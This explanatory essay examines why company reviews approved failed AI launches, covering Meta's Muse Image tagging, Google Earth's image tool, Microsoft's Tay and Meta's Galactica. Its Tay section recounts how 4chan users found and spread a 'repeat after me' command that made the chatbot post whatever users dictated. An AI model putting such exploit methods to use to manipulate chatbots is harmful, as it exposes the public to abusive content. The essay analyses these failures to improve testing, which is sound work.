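# Why internal reviews approve AI launches that outsiders at once see as wrong

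## What pre-launch review is, and how an objection can fail in it

Pre-launch review is the set of internal checks and approvals a product must pass before a company releases it to the public. At a large AI company, the product goes through automated tests, then lawyers and privacy staff must approve it, and finally an executive decides whether to release it. Most products that pass cause no scandal, but occasionally reviewers approve one that outsiders condemn within hours or days as an obvious mistake, and the company apologises or takes it down. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all had such launches since 2016.

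### The features withdrawn in summer 2026

On 7 July 2026, Meta released an image generator called Muse Image. It let users tag a public Instagram account and generate images from that person's pictures. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), this covered any adult with a public account. Meta did not tell people when someone used their likeness, and those who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes how a reporter for the technology site CNET put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

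Within two days, the critics had converged on the demand that Meta ask for permission first. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the setting "should absolutely be opt-in", as Baeza Garcia reported in *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026). The talent agency CAA wanted documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Sarah Whittle, a social media expert quoted by Straight Arrow News in *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, pointed out that a public profile also contains pictures of other people, some of them children. No opt-out can fix this, because those people have no setting to switch off. Limiting the feature to adults' accounts doesn't fix it either, because those accounts can also contain photos of children.

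Meta first defended the tool by saying it had "built-in protections" against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. The pirate picture broke none of those rules, and the protections didn't address the critics' objection, which was to the use of the face without permission. On 10 July, a little over three days after launch, Meta removed the tagging function and kept the rest of Muse Image. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA had already called the feature "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment regarding the obvious dangers", in a statement quoted in Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

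It is not publicly known who inside Meta reviewed the tagging function, what they asked or whether anyone objected, but the general process, which Meta had just rebuilt, is public. For years, human risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach users. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has done so. Humans still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides when they do.

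In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), while keeping human review for "high or novel risk" products. Five months later Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the programme, made the company's case for the change in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that AI usually does a first pass so that experts can concentrate on new and high-impact problems.

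The evidence doesn't yet support blaming the automation for the tagging function. A new image generator that uses strangers' faces seems novel enough to go to human reviewers under Meta's own rule. The company's remark about "control" also suggests that somebody considered consent and chose an opt-out.

Google had a shorter-lived failure three weeks later. On 30 July it added an image generator to Google Earth, its atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on a real place and "type whatever you want to see", according to the announcement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google suggested using it for planning sketches or to show Pompeii rebuilt. Henk van Ess, a specialist in verifying online material, asked it for a bombed hospital in Gaza, an Iranian nuclear plant, refugees on the border between Mexico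 and the US, and a crash in Amsterdam. "Nothing was refused," he told Brumfiel (2026) in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. Brumfiel's newsroom, NPR, easily made pictures of an Iranian oil island on fire and a flooded US Capitol. Google withdrew the tool the next day.

Google had considered the risk of fakes. It said it blocked "harmful topics" and marked every image with SynthID, a hidden watermark that its other tools can detect. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, that the images never appeared in the ordinary Google Earth that other people see. But the computer scientist Emily Black pointed out to Hong that SynthID is invisible to the naked eye. People also share satellite pictures as screenshots, and viewers have no reason to check them for a watermark. Early in the war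 with Iran that year, Iranian media had already carried fake pictures of damage at a US base in Bahrain, which seemed to combine Google Earth images with Google's AI. Evan Hill, who does visual investigations at the Washington Post, wondered in public "how or if this idea was red teamed internally".

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, treated the two withdrawals as a pattern, but said Meta's tool lasted a week, when Meta's own dates show three days. A third case from that summer fits the pattern less well. Meta deleted nearly all of the face-recognition software in its smart-glasses app after WIRED reported on it, but the company had said that the feature did not yet exist. The pattern goes back at least to 2024, when Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* attributed that year's stumbles at Microsoft and Google to "known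 flaws, not surprise problems".

### How a launch gets approved

Companies order and name the steps of pre-launch review differently, skip some for minor updates, and publish little about any of them. The review of a major AI launch usually begins with automated tests. Engineers run the model on a fixed collection of prompts, and a program, often another AI model, scores the answers. These tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat. They are good at catching known problems that have got worse since the last version, but they can't catch a problem nobody wrote a test for.

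Automated tests are also weak at detecting rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A clean run of 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what the public will type, and they often don't on launch day, when journalists and pranksters try the product. Teams commonly set a pass mark in advance and treat a lower score as launch-blocking, which means it stops the release until someone resolves it. Whoever is responsible for the pass mark can usually also grant an exception.

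Employees also try the product by hand, sometimes for weeks. They notice things that have no metric, such as a grating tone or an answer that is correct but creepy. But they can miss problems because they know what the product is for and mostly use it as intended. Colleagues who tag each other in a trial of something like Muse Image already know that the function exists, so it doesn't surprise them the way it surprised the CNET reporter's colleague. Testers can file a report, but they can rarely block a launch, and an impression is easy to discount when the measurements look good.

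Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave, is the natural way to find out what hostile users will do. It should have been easy on the Google Earth tool, because van Ess needed only four plain requests. If a red team did try such requests, somebody judged the results acceptable. The problem with Meta's tagging function was harder to catch this way, because red teamers normally look for ways to make a product break its rules, and the function offended people while working as designed. A red team with a list of forbidden images could have tested it for a month and correctly reported that the protections held. Red teamers usually grade what they find by severity, and somebody else decides which grades block a launch.

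The next step is sign-off, a named person's or team's recorded approval, usually limited to one kind of risk. Lawyers judge whether the product is legal and how exposed the company would be in court. Privacy staff look at what data it uses and what users have agreed to, while policy staff compare its output with the company's content rules and consider regulators. These reviewers can often block a launch, unless someone more senior overrules them. They can't easily object to something outside their remit, the set of questions a reviewer is asked and allowed to answer. If a product uses public photos, offers an opt-out and filters out violent images, three teams can each sign honestly without anyone having asked whether people will hate it. Requiring many signatures can make this worse through diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act.

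A company chooses how much power its reviewers have to block a launch, and Meta's reforms moved that power towards the people building the product. *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, from EMARKETER, cites a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts", and that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta also judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. But there is a real argument for automation. Even if "tens of thousands" of reviews means only twenty thousand a year, that is eighty every working day, and staff who must read that many forms will tick boxes too.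 Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told the same reporters that a company wanting both speed and quality needs more AI in the process, with humans checking it.

Many products next go to a small share of users or a few countries. Often this is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares their reactions. The trial is the first time the company sees how people really use the product, and it can show crashes, costs and whether people come back. But it measures only the people who use the product. It leaves out someone whose face turns up in a stranger's picture, and that picture may look like a success in the data. A small trial also can't show a harm that begins only when everybody has heard of the product. Van Ess worried less about any single fake than about officials who could now dismiss a genuine photograph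 of an atrocity as AI. In a note that Hong quoted, van Ess wrote that such an official "needs everyone to know the tool exists". The product team usually reads the results and can stop the rollout if it thinks they look bad.

An executive makes the final decision, a head of product for most launches and the chief executive for the biggest. Only this person can refuse a launch for a reason that falls outside everyone's remit, and they are usually also the one who can overrule a reviewer's block. Executives mostly work from summaries, so they never hear about a concern that was left out two levels down. They also feel launch pressure most directly, meaning anything that gives the people deciding a reason to avoid delay, such as a rival's release, an announced date or a usage target.

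Some bad launches can be expected to get through. At twenty thousand reviews a year, a process that wrongly approves one launch in ten thousand produces two public failures a year. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of how good a company's review is on average. It can still show where the process misses problems, if one can find out what happened to the objection.

### Four ways an objection fails

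If outsiders raise a good objection on launch day, it must have failed inside the company in at least one of four ways. The examples are invented, and all concern the same cooking assistant.

1. Nobody looked. The team tests the assistant on five thousand recipes and never tells it that the cook has a nut allergy.
2. Someone saw and did not speak. A tester gets a recipe with undercooked kidney beans, which are poisonous, assumes that the safety team knows, and files nothing.
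3. Someone spoke and was outweighed or overruled. The tester does file a report, and the head of product launches anyway because the press event is on Thursday.
4. Those deciding did not think it wrong. Everyone in the meeting knows that the assistant favours a sponsor's ingredients without telling users, and regards that as ordinary business.

These failures need different remedies. More testing would help with the allergy but not with the sponsor, because no test result would have changed anyone's mind. A hotline for worried staff might have caught the problem with the beans in the second example, but in the third the worry had already been reported. A single launch can also fail in several of these ways at once, with different people involved in each.

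We can tell these explanations apart only if we know what the reviewers tested, who objected, who made the decision and why they approved the launch. The public record allows only a guess about the two features of summer 2026. Meta built an opt-out and Google built a watermark, so somebody at each company had considered roughly the right subject. That counts against the first explanation in its broadest form, though Google may still have tested its topic filter too little. The fourth explanation looks most likely for Meta, which seems to have regarded an opt-out as a fair way to ask permission. But the public evidence would look the same if a privacy reviewer had objected and been overruled.

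### Where the evidence comes from

The fullest accounts of a failed launch tend to be the post-mortems that companies publish afterwards. Their writers can see the test results and the approvals, but they have reasons to be selective, because lawyers read the draft and a gap in testing is less embarrassing to admit than a decision. Neither Meta nor Google admitted even a gap in testing in its withdrawal statement. Meta referred to "feedback", and Google to people sharing images that "appear to violate our policies", which blames the users.

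Leaked documents are useful because they usually predate the outcome and so are free of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once one knows it happened. But the leaker chooses which pages to pass on, and a slide about a planned process is weak evidence of what staff later did. Worries may also go unrecorded. Senator Blackburn's office has published whistleblowers' allegations that monitors from Meta's legal department altered or blocked research on teenagers' safety and required staff to destroy data. If a company did this, the lack of a warning in its files does not show that nobody saw the problem.

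Court filings can contain material that no company would volunteer, because a judge can order a company to hand over its internal messages and witnesses testify under oath. But a complaint is one side's argument, and its claims are unproven. The plaintiff's lawyers pick the worst sentence from a long thread, and the rest of the thread may stay sealed if the parties settle.

Anonymous employees are often the only source for what people said in a meeting. Readers can't check these employees' roles or motives, and staff who lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than staff who won it. The employees also give their accounts after the failure, when it is easy to remember a vague unease as a warning.

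Allyn and Bond's report on Meta includes several of these sources. A current employee close to the review process called the automation "fairly irresponsible". That person knows the work well but also has a stake in it, because Meta was automating those reviews. The company replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". The leaked documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, but not that it had begun. There was little dispute about the scale of the change, since Protti had personally defended giving product teams more say in 90% of cases. The disagreement was over which decisions count as low-risk, and an outsider can't settle it without the list of decisions.

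## Tay, 2016: tests that did not include hostile users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way a 19-year-old American girl writes online. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft Research and the Bing search team had built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to study how people converse. On launch day a developer told BuzzFeed that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Walker, 2016). By the next day Microsoft had taken Tay offline. In about 16 hours the bot had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some praised Hitler, and others, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, denied the Holocaust.

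Many of the worst tweets came from users writing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the discovery of this command through timestamps on Twitter and on 4chan, a message board where many users enjoy provoking people. A thread about Tay opened on 4chan at 11:00 on launch day, and for almost six hours its users baited the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 someone found the command by chance. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

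Tay also posted offensive tweets without this trick. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gives a first-hand account of teasing Tay for failing to choose between the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and getting back a tweet that accused Swift of rape. So Tay had at least two faults: anyone could dictate what it tweeted, and it sometimes produced vile text by itself.

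Many commentators blamed Tay's offensive tweets on the way it learned from its users. One blogger at first agreed that the trolls' phrases had entered the bot's vocabulary, but withdrew this after finding no later tweets that reused them. The blogger guessed that "repeat after me" was a fixed rule that developers had written early on for their own use and forgotten to remove. The scripts of ALICE, a much older chatbot, included the same command. But the blogger had no access to Tay's code, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the guess is right.

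### Microsoft's tests and the critics' objections

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016). He wrote that the team had put in "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The team invited the public once it "got comfortable" with the results. Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain the oversight.

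Tay did have filters. It gave canned answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014, and about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, so the developers expected some users to raise ugly subjects. But they seem to have thought of abuse as a list of topics, and "repeat after me" works with any topic. Lee described no test in which people set out to make Tay misbehave. His "variety of conditions" could have included one, but if so, it missed the "repeat after me" command.

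Outside experts thought Microsoft should have done better. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that the company "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was already higher, though she credited it with owning the mistake, unlike a bot-maker who denied responsibility for his bots. The journalist Sarah Jeong interviewed people who ran Twitter bots, and Boing Boing (2016) quoted one of them, Rob Dubbin, on his precautions with a bot called Olivia Taters. It replied only to people who had chosen to follow it. He filtered its output, adjusted the filter when something offensive got through, and deleted bad tweets by hand. He was astonished that anyone would let a bot "tweet ten thousand times an hour" (Tay actually averaged about 6,000) and not expect to regret it.

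Dubbin's evidence is stronger than most criticism made after a failure, because he was already taking these precautions before Tay existed. As a hobbyist, he had worked out that a Twitter bot needs constant supervision, and Microsoft could have learned this by asking him.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had warned in 2008 and 2011 that developers can't be confident how software that learns from the public will behave. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), they argued more generally that even if Microsoft did not foresee this particular attack, it should have expected something unforeseen to happen. That is a good reason for caution, but testers can't use it to decide what to type. And if the blog's guess is right, their warning about learning software doesn't apply to the worst tweets, because an ordinary fixed rule produced them.

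Their practical proposal is more convincing. They wanted people to check Tay's tweets before they were public during the first day, which would have denied the trolls an audience and any sign that the attack was working. At ten seconds a tweet, one person can check 360 an hour, so checking 6,000 an hour would have taken about 17 people at a time. Microsoft could have afforded to pay them, or it could have slowed the bot down. Miller and colleagues also doubted that anyone at the company had been watching closely. They could not tell whether Microsoft took Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry.

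Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that painted pictures, called Microsoft naive but said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that most bots of this kind "are and will be vulnerable" to such attacks. Many critics recommended word filters, but Tay's reply "It was made up" contains no forbidden word, so a filter would catch it only if it also checked the question.

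No reliable public evidence shows that anyone inside Microsoft objected. An anonymous commenter on the blog post claimed to be a former employee who had left over the project's direction, but anyone could have written that, and the commenter mostly complained that Tay did not deserve to be called AI. Microsoft has not named the person who approved the launch. A week after the launch, the company presented chatbots to software developers as a major new direction. The planned presentation may have created pressure to launch, but no evidence shows that it determined Tay's launch date.

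### Why success in China was weak evidence

Microsoft had reason to be confident in Tay because it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since May 2014. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, and that its success had made the company wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". Vanian gave a lower figure, reporting that XiaoIce had chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. Either number is far larger than any laboratory test could reach, but a large sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If hardly any of those users attacked XiaoIce, their experience was a poor guide to how a bot would respond to an attack, however many of them there were.

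There were several reasons to expect fewer attacks in China. Vanian pointed out that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried what 4chan did. The journalist Peter Bright, quoted in a Santa Clara University comparison of the two bots, suggested that users also restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts, but this was an intuition that nobody has tested. Microsoft told Fortune (2016) that XiaoIce had "filtering on a range of topics", although it said so eight months after Tay and didn't list the topics.

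*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how XiaoIce's developers designed its personality. They collected the conversations of millions of people, marked each person as "desired" or not depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or similar behaviour, and modelled the bot on the desired group. They measured success by the number of active users and the average number of exchanges in a conversation, which reached 23. These are sensible measures for a companion, but a troll who spends an hour coaxing a bot into praising Hitler would raise both. Microsoft has not said whether it judged Tay the same way.

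Even the bot's record in China included a warning that Microsoft could have noticed two years before Tay. In 2014 Microsoft registered 100,000 copies of the bot on the messaging app WeChat as part of a test. Three days later WeChat's owner, Tencent, deleted nearly all of them, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. Tencent said the bot could leak people's chats, and published screenshots of it using "lewd language". Microsoft complained that it had received no notice.

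Moving a chatbot to another country also changes what counts as a failure. In 2017 Tencent removed XiaoIce from another of its apps, QQ, after the bot told a user "My Chinese dream is to go to the US", according to a later report in the South China Morning Post. Few Twitter users would have objected to that sentence. A test team has to know what its audience will find intolerable, as well as how that audience will behave.

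### Why friendly tests are convincing

Psychologists have studied people's habit of testing an idea only where they expect it to hold. Peter Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) reported the best-known experiment. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

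The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last", and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Wason said yes every time, and the student grew more confident. A set such as 1, 2, 50 would have exposed the mistake, but students rarely tried sets that their guess ruled out. Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first try. Twenty-two announced at least one wrong rule, and one never announced any.

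The students tested cases where they expected the answer "yes", a habit that Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called a positive test strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They showed, through mathematical analysis rather than a new experiment, that this strategy works well when the thing people are looking for is rare. Testing cases where they expect a "no" is therefore not always the best way for people to try to prove themselves wrong.

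Suppose 1% of the mushrooms in a forest are poisonous, and someone picks out 1% as poisonous but is right about only half of those. Testing one of the mushrooms they picked has a 50% chance of revealing an error. Testing any other mushroom has a chance of about 0.5%, because the poisonous ones they missed are scattered among the remaining 99%. The first kind of test, a positive test, is therefore about a hundred times more likely to reveal an error. Positive tests could not reveal the error Wason's students had made, because their narrow guess lay entirely inside his broad rule and every positive test had to come back "yes".

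The result of testing Tay depends on what the testers look for. Tay is pleasant in nearly every conversation, so testers who look for pleasant chats gain confidence with each one, even though a hidden fault becomes hardly less likely. Offensive replies are rare, so testers looking for them would guess at causes, such as an order to repeat a slur, and try them. This is also a positive test, and an efficient one. The team would only have needed to look for bad tweets instead of good conversations, without having to overcome a deep human bias.

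It is unclear how far this explains Microsoft's mistake. Wason's students each worked alone on a number puzzle, and the main evidence that his result applies here is one clause in Lee's apology. The team may have studied whether people enjoyed Tay simply because the project's purpose was to make something people enjoyed.

### How likely a test is to find a fault

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and testers hold 2,000 conversations of the kind the public will have. The chance that the fault appears in none of them is 0.9999^2000, or about 82%, so the testers have only an 18% chance of seeing it at all. In a million public conversations, it will appear about 100 times. The company would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of finding it before launch.

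Now suppose the same fault occurs only with one kind of prompt, such as an order to repeat something. If these prompts occur in 1 of 1,000 conversations and trigger the fault 1 time in 10, the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A tester who tries such a prompt 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of finding the fault, which is far higher than the chance from 2,000 ordinary tries. Friendly testers who never give such an order will not find it, however long they test.

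Both calculations assume that the public behaves the same way from one hour to the next, but attackers search for weaknesses deliberately, reuse what works and tell each other. Champandard's rhetorical figure of "only 0.05%" for such incidents would mean about 48 bad tweets out of Tay's 96,000. But once the instructions were on 4chan, people no longer had to find the trick by luck. If one user in ten tells Tay to repeat something offensive, using wording that always works, the rate of offensive tweets rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A rate measured on friendly users can therefore be a thousand times too low even if the test was done correctly.

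### What more testing would have caught

More testing of the same kind would probably have caught the unprovoked insults. MIT Technology Review's writer got one in a short exchange about pop music. One case can't establish a rate, but if such replies were at all common, another few thousand ordinary chats would have produced several. More common faults take fewer chats to find, and ordinary requests were enough to reveal the fault in Google's Gemini image generator in 2024.

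Testers needed to ask what a stranger could make Tay say with the "repeat after me" function. Of the four ways an objection can fail, the most likely here seems to be that nobody checked. But a crowd of trolls took almost six hours to find the command, so a small red team typing at random might have missed it. Someone who knew the older chatbots would have tried it early. If the command was a leftover rule, a developer could have found it by reading the code.

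Testing could not have settled whether Microsoft should let a program post thousands of unchecked replies an hour, in public and under the company's name. Lee argued that a company can't predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and often has to learn in public. Testing does have limits, which is a reason to begin with a slower bot or a smaller audience so that the mistakes stay small. Miller and colleagues thought a university's ethics board would probably have objected to the experiment, and they wanted it tried first on volunteers in a controlled setting. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December, starting on Kik and leaving out Twitter.

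## Galactica, 2022: a known flaw and an overstretched team

Microsoft overlooked the command that ruined Tay. Six years later, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Its makers knew its main fault and warned visitors about it, but Meta still took the public demo down after two days.

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Most models at the time learned from whatever the web contained, but the team behind Galactica wanted to choose its model's training text more carefully. The team came from Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought in 2019 that helped people find the code behind machine-learning papers. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) described training the model on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The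 team hoped that scientists would one day ask such a model their questions instead of using a search engine.

The demo opened on 15 November 2022. Visitors typed a title or a question and got back a literature review, an encyclopedia article or lecture notes. Meta called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" on its website (Ars Technica, *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled*, 2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (quoted in Gelman, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, 2022).

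### What users got

Some visitors set out to make Galactica write nonsense. The journalist Tristan Greene (2022) got it to write a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which recommended glass as a source of "dietary silicon". Others got a history of bears in space.

The more damaging tests were ordinary requests from people who already knew the answers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and wrote, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." Vice reported that Galactica credited real authors with papers that did not exist. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), the AI critic Gary Marcus judged 85% of Galactica's article about him to be false. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that it used the right buzzwords from their fields but mixed up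 the details of related algorithms.

Meta took the demo down on Thursday morning and left the model available for download. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

His actual defence was better. He said Galactica was a demo to help people write, much as a driving assistant helps a driver, and that the mass misuse of language models people had long predicted had not happened. The Decoder agreed that the flood of fake news feared after GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI, had not yet appeared. Marcus called Galactica's release an "epochal event", but two days of screenshots were weak evidence for such a large prediction.

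But only the crushed glass and the space bears count as misuse. Black used the demo for its advertised purpose. The comparison with a driving assistant also fails, because a driver can see the road, while someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar subject can't tell which sentence is wrong. People who know the subject well enough to spot the error hardly need the summary.

### What the team knew

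LeCun told Greene to read the part of the paper on toxicity and bias, and he was right that the team had run tests. One used 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one sentence was more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would rate the more stereotyped sentence as more likely half the time. Galactica did so 60.5% of the time, against 67.2% for a recent GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT-175B, another Meta model. In a second test, a program scored the toxicity of the text Galactica produced from 5,000 randomly chosen prompts, and Galactica again did better than the models it was compared with. Neither test was likely to catch the article on crushed glass, which was calm, polite and free of slurs.

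The test closest to the critics' complaint was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time. Random guessing would score a little over 20%, and a version of Galactica about a thousandth of the size scored 19%. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica beat other models but that "absolute performance is still low", and they did not treat this flaw as a reason to hold the launch. They also wrote that a way to verify a model's output was "critical for production applications", but they did not have one.

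Ross Taylor, who led the research, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the demo's "temperature" to 0.7. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely words more often, which improved the prose but made the citation flaw worse. For example, if the model gives the right reference a 60% chance and four wrong ones 10% each, it always picks the right one at a temperature of zero. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, so the model picks a wrong reference about 24% of the time. Any accuracy measured at a lower temperature was therefore a poor guide to what the public would see.

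Taylor explained the launch in a November 2023 statement, reproduced by Willison (2023). He wrote that eight people had done the work of a team ten times the size, and that they released the model "without checks", relying on four disclaimers that it could make things up. They knew what the criticisms would be, he wrote, but "we lost sight of the obvious in the workload we were under".

In his later interview with Lambert, he said the team wanted to be first, ahead of much larger rivals, and to collect real users' prompts quickly. It knew that a demo might be premature and that the community might not be ready for one, especially from Meta. "It was just a risk we decided to take," he said. If the first account is right, a few more people or another month might have saved the launch. If the second is right, the team had considered the objection and decided that speed mattered more. Both may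 be true of different people or different weeks, but he gave both accounts while explaining his own failure.

"Without checks" is also slightly too harsh, because the team had installed a word filter. The filter blocked searches for "racism", "queer theory" and "AIDS", which offended a second group of people, but it didn't stop the text about crushed glass.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave a third explanation to VentureBeat (2023). She said Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a "low-key release", and that people wrongly came to it with "a product expectation, like you would use it to actually write your papers". But LeCun had told them on launch day that it would generate a paper. Taylor also told Lambert that the team already had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a "co-pilot for writing papers". The demo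 was not that product, which is the fairest reading of Pineau's remark, but visitors had good reason to expect one.

In these accounts, neither Taylor nor Pineau names anyone outside the team who approved or opposed the demo. Meta's leadership could say no to this group, and had earlier refused to let Papers with Code host other people's models because of the legal risk. The Conversation suggested that Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which the company had dissolved earlier that year, might have helped, but there is no evidence that the team would have reviewed a research demo.

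### What hurry does to attention

The best-known experiment on hurry is John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in another building. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger, and the rest on jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students they were late, some they should go straight over, and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

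Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. The subject of the talk made less difference. Of those about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, and with so few people that gap could be due to chance. Having the right idea in mind did not reliably make students act on it. Similarly, Taylor's team had just written a paper that discussed hallucination, the field's word for a model making things up.

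Darley and Batson thought hurry had worked in two ways. Some late students said they had not taken in, as they passed, that the man might need help. Others had noticed, and arrived looking anxious because they had chosen the waiting experimenter over him. These reactions resemble Taylor's two accounts, one of an oversight and the other of an uncomfortable choice. In a 1978 follow-up, also with 40 students, Batson and colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed the experimenter badly needed them on time.

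The resemblance is suggestive at best. Both experiments were small, and nobody seems to have repeated the original on a scale large enough to establish the size of the effect. The students also had a minute or two, alone, to decide about a stranger, whereas Taylor's team worked together for months and could have asked a few outside scientists to try the demo for an afternoon.

### Knowing too much to see the problem

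People who know something also tend to misjudge how things look to those who don't. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber measured this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). One group of students saw past figures for real companies and predicted a later year's earnings. A second group, who also saw the actual earnings, guessed the first group's predictions. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they would have been paid more for ignoring them. When students traded on their guesses in a market, the bias shrank by about half.

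For her doctoral thesis at Stanford (1990), Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to get half of them right. But the listeners heard only knocking, and they named 3 songs out of 120.

Newton's study remained an unpublished thesis, which is a reason for some caution about her numbers. The general bias is better supported, though it may be smaller than early reports suggested. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven versions of a related experiment, on predicting what a mistaken person will do, and estimated the true effect at less than half the size first reported.

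The bias could explain the wording of Galactica's warning. According to Analytics India Magazine, every result came with the words "Outputs may be unreliable. Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." To the team this was a plain description of the fault, but few people outside the field knew "hallucinate" in that sense in 2022. The bias explains the outcry much less well, because the critics who led it were AI researchers and linguists who understood the warning. Taylor also says that the team had foreseen their criticisms, which people with this bias should fail to do.

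### Why the disclaimers did not help

Even in plainer words, the warning wouldn't have helped readers find out which text was false, because it appeared on every result, right or wrong. Suppose the model invents one reference in ten. An article with 20 references then has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of containing no invented ones, and the reader has to look up all 20 to know. Those checks take up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, and readers in a hurry skip them.

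Disclaimers are also lost when people copy the text. Black said a warning was not enough. His main fear was that Galactica's prose would slip into scientific papers, whose readers would not see a notice on Meta's website.

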